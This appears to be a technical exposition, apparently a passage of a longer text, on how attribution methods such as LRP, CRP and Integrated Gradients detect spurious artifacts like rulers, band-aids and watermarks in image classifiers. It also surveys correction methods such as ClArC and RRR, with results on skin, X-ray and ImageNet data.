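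The same procedure gave a different result for a picture of a surfer in swimming trunks. When Achtibat and colleagues switched off the channels most relevant on the surfer's bare skin, the classifier's confidence in "swimming trunks" fell quickly.

One of the watermark channels, number 361, also had high relevance in other classes. Pictures of whistles, mops, screws, mosquito nets and can openers had similar watermarks, some of them hard to see with the naked eye. But the channel also responded to the whiskers of pumas and the threads of spider webs, which are valid features. High relevance in channel 361 can therefore mean that the classifier is using an artifact in one class and a valid feature in another.

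The experiment with the safe shows only that the network could classify one photograph correctly without the watermark. It doesn't show what would happen if the watermark appeared on a picture of something else. Adding an artifact to an image of another class tests whether it can cause an error, which is closer to the question of harm than whether the classifier needs it.

Achtibat and colleagues tried both on a VGG16 network trained on ISIC images. CRP had led them to channel 248 in a late layer, which responds to colourful band-aids (the patches from the first section). They took 160 random images without a band-aid and inserted one into the activations instead of the pixels. If $Z$ holds a layer's activations for the image, $Z'$ holds those for an image with a band-aid, and $M$ is 1 at the band-aid's position and 0 elsewhere, the new activations are

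$$Z(\alpha) = Z + \alpha \, M \circ (Z' - Z).$$

Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 blends the band-aid in gradually. On average, the score for ordinary moles rose more than that of any other class, and the score for melanoma fell the most. Channel 248 and two other band-aid channels gained relevance. In 25 images that did contain a band-aid, the researchers replaced the band-aid's activations with the average activations for plain skin. The score for ordinary moles then fell, and channel 248 lost relevance.

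Some predictions changed class in these experiments. Achtibat and colleagues illustrate this with single images and don't report how often it happened, so their results are better evidence for the direction of the dependence than for its size. Nauta and colleagues' classifier missed most cancers when they pasted patches into the images, which suggests that the dependence can be very large.

### What an attribution leaves open

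Relevance and harm differ partly because the choice of LRP rule changes the ruler's relevance but not the effect of removing the ruler.

Positive and negative relevance can also cancel out and hide an artifact. If one ruler channel raises the melanoma score by 2 and another lowers it by 2, an ordinary heatmap shows no relevance on the ruler, but the ruler could still change the decision on a photograph that activates only one of the channels.

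A classifier may also use a feature unrelated to the class to remove noise from another feature. Wilming and colleagues discussed such features, known as suppressor variables, in 2023. The two-channel noise example used to explain concept directions also applies to heatmaps. Suppose a classifier measures how red a lesion is under reddish light. The lesion reads 4, of which 1 comes from the lesion and 3 from the lamp. The plain skin beside it reads 3, all from the lamp. The classifier subtracts the skin reading from the lesion reading and gets the correct value of 1.

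The basic rule gives the lesion a relevance of 4 and the plain skin −3, so the classifier relies heavily on the background. This makes it more accurate, because without the background every lesion under a red lamp would look red. Deleting the background would raise the score from 1 to 4, which would look like evidence that the background is an artifact. Changing the lamp is a better test. Under neutral light the lesion and skin readings are 1 and 0, and the score is still 1.

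#### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a more general limit. Their theorems apply to methods that compare the input with a baseline $\mu$, such as a black picture or the training data, and that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions $\Phi_j$ add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its average output over the baseline:

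$$\sum_j \Phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu} f(X).$$

A method is linear if, for any model that is a sum of single-feature functions, it gives each feature the attribution that feature would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP have both properties.

The user wants to know how the output behaves when one feature moves by at most $\delta$ from its present value. For example, the user may want to decide between "the output doesn't change" and "the output changes by at least $\varepsilon$". If the user decides from the attributions alone, then whatever procedure the user follows,

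$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Here sensitivity is the chance of correctly answering that the output changes, and specificity is the chance of correctly answering that it doesn't, both in the worst case among all models that fit the description. Someone who ignores the attributions and answers "it changes" with probability $\tau$ has a sensitivity of $\tau$ and a specificity of $1 - \tau$, so using the attributions isn't guaranteed to be better than guessing.

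The theorem requires some of the baseline to lie outside the interval being studied. It also requires the class of models to include functions that behave in the chosen way inside the interval and continue outside it in two straight pieces. Bilodeau and colleagues note that neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

Three functions of a single feature give the idea of the proof. The feature's value is 1 and the baseline is 0:

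- $f_A$ rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- $f_B$ rises from 0 to 1 by the time the feature reaches 0.5, then stays flat.
- $f_C$ rises to 1 at 0.5, then falls back to 0.

Completeness requires the attribution to equal $f(1) - f(0)$, which is 1 for $f_A$ and $f_B$ and 0 for $f_C$. But a small change in the input near 1 changes $f_C$ the most, $f_A$ less, and $f_B$ not at all. A function's behavior far from the input can produce any attribution, regardless of its behavior nearby.

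The theorem concerns small changes, but removing an artifact is usually a large one. If removal means setting the feature to its baseline value, $f(1) - f(0)$ correctly measures the effect of removal for all three functions. But when several features interact, an attribution can differ from that effect. For $x = (2, 1, 1)$ and an all-zero baseline, Integrated Gradients also gives the ruler 4, although removing it lowers the score by 2.

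LRP doesn't meet the conditions, because its relevances add up to the score itself rather than to the difference between that score and the score of a baseline the user can choose. In a network without biases, the two are equal for an all-zero baseline, because that input has a score of zero. But doubling all the inputs of such a network doubles its score, so it can't represent the constant, nonzero functions that the argument needs. A network with biases can represent them, but then the relevances don't add up exactly to the score.

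Several LRP rules aren't linear either. For the score $x_1 - x_2$ and the input $(2, 1)$, the positive-weight rule gives $x_1$ a relevance of 1, but it would give $x_1$ a relevance of 2 if the score were just $x_1$.

The proof therefore doesn't carry over to LRP or CRP, but that is a weak defence of them because the ruler example doesn't depend on it. However, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the plain gradient reliably shows whether a sufficiently small change in a feature affects the output. The basic rule multiplies the gradient by the input, so it shares this advantage unless the input is zero.

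Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether attributions identify influential features in practice. On image data, Integrated Gradients, SHAP, the gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME (which fits a simple model around one input) did about as well as guessing. The researchers treated each pixel as a separate feature and changed it by up to 10% of its range, so the result is weak evidence about whole rulers. Their recommendation to define the change that matters and then run the model on many changed inputs also applies to rulers.

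### Adding the artifact

For artifacts, the most direct version of this is the spurious score, which Adebayo and colleagues used to check their networks before testing any explanations. Let $c$ be an artifact that accompanied class $j$ in training. They take images that don't contain $c$ and that the classifier doesn't assign to class $j$, add $c$ to each, and count how many switch to $j$:

$$SC_{c,j}(f) = P\big(\arg\max f(x + c) = j \;\big|\; \arg\max f(x) \ne j\big),$$

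where $x + c$ is the image with the artifact added. If 180 out of 200 images switch, the score is 0.9. Adebayo and colleagues called a network "spurious" if the score was above 0.85 for any of their artifacts, and "normal" if it was below 0.1 for all artifacts and all classes.

The three-input network has a spurious score of 1 for the ruler. Any lesion without a ruler that it classifies as benign has $x_1 + x_2 \le 2.5$. Adding a ruler with $x_3 = 1$ gives a score of

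$$x_1 + x_2 + 2(2 - 0.5x_1) = 4 + x_2,$$

which is always above the threshold. The ruler was unnecessary for both melanomas in the first table, yet it can turn every benign result into a false alarm.

The thresholds suited an experiment that needed clear-cut networks, but they aren't safety limits. A network with a score of 0.5 counts as neither spurious nor normal, even though the artifact would change half of its decisions. The score also doesn't use the true labels, so some of those changes may correct mistakes.

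A ruler pasted into an image may have the wrong shadow or sharpness, and a grey rectangle in place of a ruler may affect the classifier as much as the ruler did. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Spurious Features Everywhere* that masking exactly the object leaves its outline visible, while a box around the object can hide much of the picture. Making the same edit elsewhere in the image, as Nauta and colleagues did when they painted over random spots, gives some idea of how much the editing itself affects the classifier.

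Inserting a band-aid into the activations avoids visible seams, but may produce a combination of activations that no photograph would. Some artifacts, such as a hair that crosses the lesion, are much easier to add than to remove. Software can blur or brighten any image, but it can't restore detail missing from a blurred one.

### Errors on unedited images

Real photographs avoid these problems if some are exceptions to the usual correlation between artifact and class. The investigator sorts the test images by class and by whether they contain the artifact, then measures accuracy in each group. If rulers usually accompany melanomas, the important groups are benign lesions with a ruler and melanomas without one. A large drop in accuracy in either group is evidence of actual errors, not just of the artifact's influence on the score.

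Measuring accuracy by group requires labels for the artifact and enough images in the rare groups. If only ten benign images have rulers, each one changes that group's accuracy by ten percentage points. A group with no images, such as malignant lesions with a patch in Nauta and colleagues' data, can only be tested with edited images.

The groups may also differ in ways other than the artifact, as the benign images with and without patches probably did. Comparing groups works best alongside editing, because editing isolates the artifact's effect and the comparison shows whether errors occur on real images.

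The amount of harm also depends on how often the unusual combination occurs. Suppose real patches had the same effect as the pasted ones, which lowered detection by 69.5 percentage points. If 2% of a clinic's melanomas had a patch beside them, the classifier would miss about 140 more melanomas in every 10,000. If 0.1% did, it would miss about 7 more. The images can't show this frequency, so someone has to find out how the clinic takes its photographs.

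#### Harmful features in ImageNet

Neuhaus and colleagues searched for errors on real images across all of ImageNet. They distinguish three kinds of feature. A correlated feature, such as a bird feeder in photos of hummingbirds, often appears with a class but doesn't imply it. It becomes spurious when the classifier uses it as evidence for the class. It becomes harmful when the feature alone, without the object, is enough to make the classifier predict the class.

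To find candidates, they split each class's score into contributions from principal components of the network's last hidden layer. For each of the leading components, they started with a plain grey image and altered it to increase the component's contribution as much as possible. A component was suspect if the resulting image did not show the class object but the network still confidently reported that class, for example if it reported a hummingbird when the image showed only a bird feeder. One person inspected ten components for each class, which took about 13 hours in total. After a second person checked the results, 322 features from 233 classes remained.

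An earlier search, which produced the Salient ImageNet data set, had flagged 630 features in 357 classes. Its main criterion was whether a neuron's activation map lay off the object. Neuhaus and colleagues consider it unclear whether those features are harmful, because adding noise to them made no significant difference to classification. (The two searches used different networks and inspected different numbers of components, so the totals aren't directly comparable.)

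*Spurious Features Everywhere* looked for proof of harm in OpenImages, a collection of 9 million photographs. For each of 100 features, it collected 75 pictures that contained the feature but not the class object, and that at least two of four classifiers still assigned to the class. The classifiers labeled pictures of feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as freight cars and eucalyptus leaves as koalas. They even labeled a feeder with bees on it as a hummingbird, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

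The classifiers made a second kind of error when they mistook many fountains for fireboats. Water jets appear with both, but more often with fireboats in the training images. This error is stronger evidence of harm than mislabeling an empty feeder, because ImageNet's standard 1,000 classes include one for fountains but none for feeders, so a classifier that must choose one of those classes can't label the feeder correctly.

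Neuhaus and colleagues use the resulting data set, Spurious ImageNet, to compare classifiers. Their spurious score, which differs from Adebayo and colleagues' measure of the same name, is the chance that a classifier gives a class a higher probability on a real test image of that class than on a picture with only the spurious feature, averaged over the 100 classes. A classifier that doesn't rely on these features should score 1.

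| Classifier | Trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes only | First trained on a larger ImageNet with more classes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ConvNeXt-L | 0.803 | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | 0.850 | 0.917 |

More varied training data helped but didn't solve the problem. The network used for the search scored only 0.630. Neuhaus and colleagues blame the training images more than the classifiers, because quite different networks share the same weaknesses.

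A classifier can get a high score and still make errors. If it gives every real hummingbird a probability of 0.99 and every feeder 0.90, its score is a perfect 1, but it calls all the feeders hummingbirds. The researchers also selected the pictures because classifiers got them wrong, so we can't tell from the data set how often such errors happen in ordinary use.

The requirement that the feature be sufficient on its own is also strict. A ruler that changes the prediction only in doubtful cases would not meet it, although it could cause false alarms in a clinic. Few medical fields have millions of spare images to search for examples such as a patch beside a melanoma.

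### When no single concept decides

Testing one concept at a time can miss an artifact if the classifier has other evidence for the same decision. For $x = (1, 2, 1)$, the lesion and ruler channels each contribute 3 to the melanoma score, and removing either one leaves the score above 2.5. Removing only the ruler would therefore not change the decision, although the ruler is enough to produce it.

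Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that preserves the prediction when the method erases every other concept on a list. A contrastive explanation is a set whose erasure changes the prediction while all the other concepts stay. Both have to be minimal, so leaving out any member would break them. For the small network, with its two channels as the concepts, they are as follows:

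| Input | Contributions of lesion and ruler | Enough to keep "melanoma" | Erasure changes the decision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $(2, 1, 1)$ | 3 and 2 | lesion | lesion |
| $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 and 3 | ruler | ruler |
| $(1, 2, 1)$ | 3 and 3 | lesion, or ruler | lesion and ruler together |

These sets separate the first two inputs, which the ruler's relevance of 4 did not.

Canizales and colleagues take directions for 150 to 300 concepts from CLIP's text encoder and map a real network's activations into CLIP's space. One of their three ways to erase a concept is to make the activations perpendicular to its direction while keeping the strengths of the concepts that should stay.

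Checking every combination of 200 concepts would be impossible. The method therefore assumes monotonicity: restoring an erased concept never moves the classifier away from its original prediction. Running the last part of the network once is then enough to check a set. There is reported evidence for this assumption, but an artifact that counts against a class, as the patches count against melanoma, can violate it.

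One study tested CLIP, ResNet18 and VGG19 on photographs and satellite images. When VGG19 misclassified lakes as pasture, one algorithm found an average of over 10,000 abductive explanations per image. But ten or fewer explanations were enough to cover every image in most of the groups studied, and sets of one or two concepts usually applied to more images than larger sets.

Some of the explanations are hard to believe. For CLIP's correct classifications of ships, one of the five most common sets consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea". For satellite images of crops, one of the top five sets contained only "fairy". CLIP may respond to something unexpected, or a direction computed from the word "sausage" may represent something other than sausages in a picture.

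Erasure also has a weakness, because removing one concept can change the strength of others. The perpendicular method leaves anything outside the list of concepts in the activations, so concepts judged "enough" have only been shown to be enough together with this remainder.

Canizales and colleagues asked a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, which concepts were relevant to each class. This helps sort thousands of explanations, but it doesn't replace a dermatologist's judgement about white streaks. A contrastive explanation of an error also doesn't guarantee a correction, because erasing the concepts changes the wrong answer, possibly to another wrong one.

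### Choosing what to test

All of these tests need a suspected artifact to start from, and the best argument for relevance methods is that they can supply one. CRP pointed to channel 248, which led to the band-aid experiments. The relevance of channel 361 led researchers to faint watermarks in classes that nobody had set out to examine. Testing can then rule out false leads, which were common in the CRP user study.

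To test for harm, someone has to turn the explanation into a claim that could be wrong. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, make falsifiability a condition for using explanations to evaluate models. They cite an earlier criticism by Leavitt and Morcos that heatmaps often help researchers build intuitions without producing a testable hypothesis. For example, the claim that a classifier looks at the ruler is hard to refute, but a researcher could instead predict that adding a ruler to benign lesions will at least double the false alarms, which is easy to check.

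Adebayo and colleagues advise investigators who want to confirm a suspected artifact to use images that contain it and compute the heatmap for the class it accompanied in training.

Ranking features by relevance still does not rank them by harm. Suppose a benign lesion has a faint ruler beside it, with $x = (2, 0.4, 0.55)$. The channels have activations of 2.4 and 0.1, and the score is 2.6, just above the threshold. The positive-weight rule gives darkness 2, irregularity 0.4 and the ruler 0.2, so the ruler ranks last, with 8% of the score. Without the ruler, the score is 2.4 and the network correctly classifies the lesion as benign. An investigator who tested only darkness, the most relevant feature, would have missed that the ruler caused the error.

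## Suppressing an artifact concept

Anders and colleagues developed Class Artifact Compensation (ClArC) to correct an existing classifier when tests show that it makes errors because of an artifact, such as rulers in the images. They point out that deleting the images with rulers and training a new network would also discard the valid features in those images, and that training from scratch can take a great deal of computation. ClArC models the artifact as a concept activation vector (CAV), which requires only yes-or-no labels for the artifact.

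Correcting a network also tests the earlier search for the artifact. If the direction it found carries the artifact's influence, removing that direction should prevent the errors the artifact causes and leave other decisions unchanged.

### Projecting the direction out

Projective ClArC (P-ClArC) changes a layer's activations while the network runs and doesn't touch the weights. Let $v$ be the CAV, scaled to length 1, and let $z^-$ be the average activations of images without the artifact. The method replaces the activations $a$ with

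$$a' = a - \big(v \cdot (a - z^-)\big)\, v.$$

The factor in front of the last $v$ measures how far the image lies from a typical clean image in the direction of the artifact. The formula subtracts this amount, so every image ends up with the same value along $v$, and everything at right angles to $v$ is unchanged.

In the three-input network, the ruler direction is $(0, 1)$ and the ruler channel is zero in images without a ruler, so P-ClArC sets that channel to zero. The channel has weight 2 in the score. For the benign lesion $(1, 0, 1)$, the channel's activation was 1.5, so the score drops from 4 to 1, which is below the threshold of 2.5 and corrects the error. For the melanoma $(2, 1, 1)$, the activation was 1, so the score drops from 5 to 3 and stays above the threshold.

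The method works this neatly only if all other concepts are orthogonal to $v$, which Anders and colleagues call a strong assumption. They also distinguish suppressing an artifact from unlearning it. P-ClArC only suppresses the artifact, because the network can't adapt its weights to rely on other features.

### Fine-tuning the network

Augmentive ClArC (A-ClArC) gives the network that chance. It uses the same formula, but replaces $z^-$ with $z^+$, the average activations of images *with* the artifact:

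1. Freeze every layer up to the one where the CAV was computed, so that the direction keeps its meaning.
2. Pick training images at random from all classes and move their activations to the artifact's average value along $v$.
3. Continue training the later layers with the correct labels.

The artifact now accompanies every class, so it no longer helps to predict any of them. Anders and colleagues first tried this directly on pixels, using the coloured digits that had misled several of their networks. They trained the networks further with the colour added to all ten classes. Every network then performed nearly as well on fully coloured test images as on a realistic test set.

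Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues, in *From Hope to Safety*, propose a more direct method, Right Reason ClArC (RR-ClArC). It also freezes the lower layers, but it adds a penalty to the training loss instead of adding the artifact to the activations. If $g$ is the part of the network after the chosen layer, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{RR} = \big(\nabla_a g(a) \cdot v\big)^2,$$

multiplied by a strength $\lambda$. The quantity in parentheses is the directional derivative that TCAV uses. In the three-input network it equals 2, so the penalty is 4, and training can reduce it by giving the ruler channel less weight in the score.

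RR-ClArC multiplies each class score by a random sign so that the derivatives of different classes don't always cancel when added. For example, if a ruler raises the melanoma score by 2 and lowers the mole score by 2, the plain sum is zero, and so is the penalty, which is the square of the sum. With random signs, the two derivatives cancel half of the time and add up to 4 or −4 the other half, so the average penalty is $(0 + 16)/2 = 8$, which equals $2^2 + 2^2$.

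The penalty can also apply to a single class. Dreyer and colleagues added a timestamp to ImageNet pictures of tench, a fish, and then corrected the network. P-ClArC and A-ClArC reduced accuracy on classes such as digital clocks and scoreboards, where displayed numbers are a valid feature. RR-ClArC preserved accuracy on these classes when it penalized only the tench score.

### Penalizing pixels inside a mask

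An older method, Right for the Right Reasons (RRR), works on the pixels. Someone marks the artifact in each image with a mask $M$, which is 1 on the artifact and 0 elsewhere, and the training loss gets an extra term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{RRR} = \lVert M \circ \nabla_x \mathcal{L} \rVert^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the classification error. The network pays a price whenever a small change in the marked pixels would affect its error.

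RRR needs no concept direction, but it needs a mask for every affected image and an artifact with an outline. For a change in brightness, the mask has to cover the whole image, including the lesion. *Reveal to Revise* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2023) uses a variant that penalizes the cosine similarity between the mask and the size of the gradient at each pixel. If the mask covers an entire image of four pixels, the similarity is 1 when all four gradients are equally large and 0.5 when only one is nonzero. Training then rewards the network for relying on fewer pixels, regardless of which ones. Dreyer and colleagues found that RRR did tend to shift attention to arbitrary features when the artifact was diffuse.

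They compared the methods on two diffuse artifacts and two with a clear location. The diffuse ones were extra brightness in hand X-rays and a barely visible text message hidden in the lowest bits of the pixel values of skin images. The others were the timestamp and the shirt collars in CelebA, which a network had learned to treat as evidence against blond hair. The table gives VGG-16's percentage accuracy on test images with the artifact.

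| Correction | Brightness | Hidden message | Timestamp | Collar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 49.8 | 34.9 | 43.5 | 82.8 |
| RRR | 49.8 | 42.8 | 49.6 | 91.2 |
| P-ClArC | 77.4 | 49.0 | 62.6 | 60.8 |
| A-ClArC | 69.0 | 49.5 | 60.9 | 90.4 |
| RR-ClArC | 77.7 | 57.0 | 62.6 | 92.6 |

RR-ClArC had or tied for the highest accuracy in all 12 combinations of network and data set, but accuracy on clean images fell by as much as 5.5 percentage points (from 84.2% to 78.7% for EfficientNet on skin images). On VGG-16, RR-ClArC took about 20% longer to train than ordinary fine-tuning, while RRR took 73% longer.

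RR-ClArC also worked better with Pattern-CAVs than with the weights of a linear classifier. Strengthening the penalty improved accuracy only up to a point, after which accuracy fell. A badly aligned CAV makes the drop worse, because a strong penalty then suppresses useful features too.

### The Reveal to Revise cycle

*Reveal to Revise* combines the search for artifacts with their correction in a cycle of four steps:

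1. Find suspicious behaviour with SpRAy or by looking at concepts with CRP.
2. Label the affected images, compute a CAV and use its heatmap to locate the artifact.
3. Correct the network with ClArC, RRR or a similar method.
4. Insert the artifact into test images and measure accuracy and the artifact's remaining relevance, then start again if necessary.

Thresholding the CAV heatmap produces the mask that RRR needs, which removes much of the manual work. The researchers can also use the heatmap to cut an artifact out of one image and paste it into another for the fourth step.

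Pahde and colleagues found an unexpected artifact in X-rays used to estimate children's bone age. Radiographers place a lead letter "L" beside the hand to mark the side of the body. The images in the data set are scaled so that all hands appear a similar size, which makes the letter look larger beside hands that are actually smaller. A network can therefore estimate age from the size of the letter. Pahde and colleagues found this artifact with CRP, but SpRAy produced no matching cluster.

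They then corrected a VGG-16 network for three artifacts in skin images, one after another, keeping the earlier penalties so that the network wouldn't relearn the old artifacts.

| After correcting for | Relevance on skin marker | Relevance on band-aid | Relevance on ruler |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | 18.4% | 45.5% | 24.2% |
| skin markers | 13.1% | 35.0% | 21.3% |
| skin markers and band-aids | 12.8% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
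| all three | 14.6% | 15.7% | 8.5% |

Correcting for skin markers also reduced the relevance of band-aids, probably because the network represents both with some of the same features. The SpRAy cluster of band-aid images disappeared after the second round. The corrections affected decisions much less than relevance. Over the whole cycle, accuracy rose from 71.5% to 74.5% on images with an inserted band-aid and from 71.8% to 72.4% on images with an inserted skin marker.

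A correction can fail even when the search found the right artifact. Pahde and colleagues inserted the words "Clever Hans" into images of one class, so they knew which artifact VGG-16 had learned. P-ClArC still left accuracy on images with the text at 19.1%, and A-ClArC raised it only to 21.0%. The researchers fine-tuned only the last layers, which may not have been enough for the network to learn another strategy.

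### Collateral damage

Suppressing a direction also removes part of any valid concept that overlaps with it. In the earlier example, the ruler direction is $(1, 0)$ and the pigment direction is $(0.6, 0.8)$. A lesion with 2 units of pigment has activations $(1.2, 1.6)$, so a later layer that measures pigment outputs $0.6 \times 1.2 + 0.8 \times 1.6 = 2$. For a lesion without pigment, it outputs 0. P-ClArC gives both lesions the same first activation, which reduces the difference between these outputs to $0.8 \times 1.6 = 1.28$, a 36% loss of the pigment signal even if neither photograph contains a ruler.

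The losses in real networks can be far larger. In Dreyer and colleagues' experiments, P-ClArC reduced VGG-16's accuracy on ordinary CelebA images from 93.7% to 56.6%, and EfficientNet's accuracy on ordinary skin images from 84.2% to 19.7%.

Some of the damage comes from a poorly defined concept. Anders and colleagues tried to remove rounded picture corners from the ImageNet class "stole", but every example image with rounded corners also showed the same person in the same blue stole. At an early layer, P-ClArC reduced the relevance of the corners. At a later layer, it mainly reduced the relevance of the stole, and the corners became more relevant. The CAV had captured both features, and which one P-ClArC mainly suppressed depended on which one the layer represented better.

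In *Reactive Model Correction*, Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues computed a direction for bright reflections in a ResNet18 trained on skin images, using pairs of images with and without an added reflection. Clean images with pale skin or white patches also had high values along this direction. Some white structures are a possible sign of cancer, so correcting for reflections could remove evidence that a dermatologist would want the network to use.

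### Suppressing a concept only when needed

Bareeva and colleagues illustrate their solution with a classifier that uses hurdles to recognize horses. The direction for hurdles overlaps with the one for stripes, and the network needs stripes to tell zebras from horses. If P-ClArC suppresses the hurdle direction in every picture, the network may misclassify zebras as horses. A reactive correction suppresses the direction only if the network predicts "horse" and the picture contains a hurdle, so it doesn't change correct zebra predictions.

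Their method, R-ClArC, first runs the network normally and uses a rule $r(x)$ to list the artifacts that need suppressing in image $x$. If the list is empty, the prediction stands. Otherwise, the activations go through the projection before the later layers run again. For several artifacts, the CAVs form the columns of a matrix $V$, and the projection becomes

$$a' = a - V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top(a - z^-).$$

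The rule can depend on the predicted class, on a detector for the artifact (such as the CAV itself), or on both. It could also depend on the artifact's relevance, the type of strategy behind the prediction, or an expert's decision, but Bareeva and colleagues tested only rules based on the predicted class and the artifact's presence.

The hurdle example is an illustration without measurements. For a numerical test, they generated pictures of artificial birds in ten classes and added up to ten kinds of background object to half of the training images of one class. Suppressing all ten objects in every picture reduced ResNet18's accuracy on clean images from 93.3% to 3.6%. With both conditions in place, it stayed at 93.3%. (P-ClArC classified every picture that contained the objects correctly, and all of those belonged to one class. It had probably started to assign almost everything to that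 class.)

The correction on ISIC 2019 covered reflections, band-aids and skin markers together. Each table cell gives the percentage accuracy on clean images, then the accuracy when every image has an added reflection.

| Network | No correction | P-ClArC | Reactive, by class | Reactive, by class and presence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet18 | 83.3 / 50.1 | 61.0 / 45.1 | 83.3 / 59.5 | 83.0 / 50.3 |
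| VGG16 | 79.5 / 20.1 | 63.8 / 56.8 | 78.2 / 47.7 | 79.2 / 27.4 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 85.3 / 57.9 | 51.5 / 51.7 | 78.6 / 65.7 | 84.4 / 63.0 |

The reactive versions prevent most of the damage to clean images, though the strictest rule does so partly by changing very little. It improved accuracy on images with reflections by 0.2 points for ResNet18 and by 7 points for VGG16, compared with 37 for P-ClArC. If the detector misses the artifact, the original error remains. When suppression is applied, it can still remove valid features.

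#### Results on medical images

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde and colleagues applied these corrections to the artifacts they had inserted into three collections of medical images. They compared each corrected ResNet50 with one given the same extra training without a correction. The table shows accuracy when every test image contains the artifact.

| Correction | Microscope circle, ISIC | Timestamp, HyperKvasir | Brightness, CheXpert |
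| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 28% | 62% | 44% |
| RRR | 51% | 82% | not tested |
| RR-ClArC | 76% | 96% | 79% |
| Reactive P-ClArC | 60% | 92% | 76% |

With RR-ClArC, accuracy on clean images was 86%, 97% and 82%, so the artifacts now lower accuracy by 10 points on ISIC and very little on the other two. These are large improvements, but the researchers knew which images contained the artifacts, and for RRR they also used the exact masks. A correction based on an incomplete cluster of examples might do worse.

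The artifact's relevance also fell, and the TCAV score moved closer to 0.5. Its distance from 0.5 was 0.00, 0.07 and 0.00 on the three data sets after RR-ClArC, compared with 0.19 on ISIC and 0.30 on HyperKvasir after RRR. This comparison almost inevitably favours RR-ClArC, because RR-ClArC trains the network to reduce the derivative whose sign TCAV counts.

### When relevance and accuracy disagree

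Lower relevance and fewer errors often occur together, but sometimes only one of them changes. The table shows three such cases, two from *Reveal to Revise* and one from Bareeva and colleagues. The green box in the last row is a backdoor. They added it to some pictures of one artificial bird species and changed their labels to another.

| Network and artifact | Correction | Relevance on the artifact | Accuracy on images with it |
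| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16, inserted text | RRR | 76.3% → 12.0% | 19.1% → 32.4% |
| EfficientNet-B0, inserted text | A-ClArC | 63.9% → 65.6% | 30.2% → 79.4% |
| VGG16, green box | Reactive P-ClArC, by class | 22.7% → 11.3% | 27.3% → 27.3% |

In the first case, the heatmaps suggest that RRR nearly solved the problem, yet the network still misclassified two thirds of the images with the text. In the second case, A-ClArC prevented most of the errors, although the heatmaps suggest no improvement. TCAV can mislead in the same way. When Dreyer and colleagues used RRR to correct a ResNet-18 for collars, accuracy on the affected images rose from 58.3% to 74.7%, but the TCAV score moved further from 0.5, from 0.21 to 0.92.

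After a correction that targets relevance or gradients, falling relevance is weak evidence that the network has stopped using the artifact, because the network may have lowered the penalty in another way. For example, the score's response to a ruler could rise and then stay flat, as Cui and Fan's function does. On the flat part, the gradient is zero, so there is no gradient penalty and gradient times input gives the ruler no relevance, although removing the ruler would still lower the score. A penalty on the gradient can push a network towards this response. Anders and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that add explanations to the training loss, because training can change a network's heatmaps without changing its predictions.

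Relevance can also stay high after a successful correction. If the inserted text adds 2 to the score of every class, it appears in every class's heatmap but can't change which score is highest. Pahde and colleagues offer a related explanation for the A-ClArC result. They suggest that the method encourages the network to develop other strategies but doesn't penalize it for using the artifact.

Accuracy on reversed groups (benign lesions with a ruler and melanomas without one) avoids both problems. A network that still relies on the ruler will misclassify many of these images, whatever its heatmaps look like. Ordinary test accuracy can't replace this measure because a slight fall could mean either that the correction worked or that it damaged the network. Anders and colleagues expect such a fall after a successful correction, since the artifact was helping the network on the original test set.

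How researchers produce the reversed images also matters. For artifacts that are hard to add to a picture, Anders and colleagues added the CAV to the activations and tested whether P-ClArC restored the predictions. P-ClArC removes that same CAV, so it would pass this test even if the direction had nothing to do with the artifact. They acknowledge this and use heatmaps to check separately what the CAV represents. For the coloured digits, they recoloured the pixels instead. There, P-ClArC improved accuracy with a real CAV but greatly reduced it with a random direction, so the improvement depended on having found a meaningful direction.

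### Choosing a correction with few examples

Reversed images are usually scarce, which makes it hard to choose a method or a value for $\lambda$. Suppose one correction classifies 60% of benign lesions with rulers correctly and another 80%. If the validation set contains only five such lesions, the worse correction has a 36% chance of doing at least as well as the better one, compared with about 0.1% if it contains 100.

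Delzer and Bender's reproducibility study from April 2026 compared correction methods on scarce and heavily imbalanced data. It found that model selection became unreliable when the minority groups were tiny. Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation performed best, but Bender also co-developed that method, so an independent comparison would be useful. The study used both true group labels and labels produced by SpRAy. The SpRAy labels are closer to practice, because an investigator who has just discovered an artifact won't have a complete list of the images that contain it. Mistakes in the list affect both the correction and the accuracy used to judge it.
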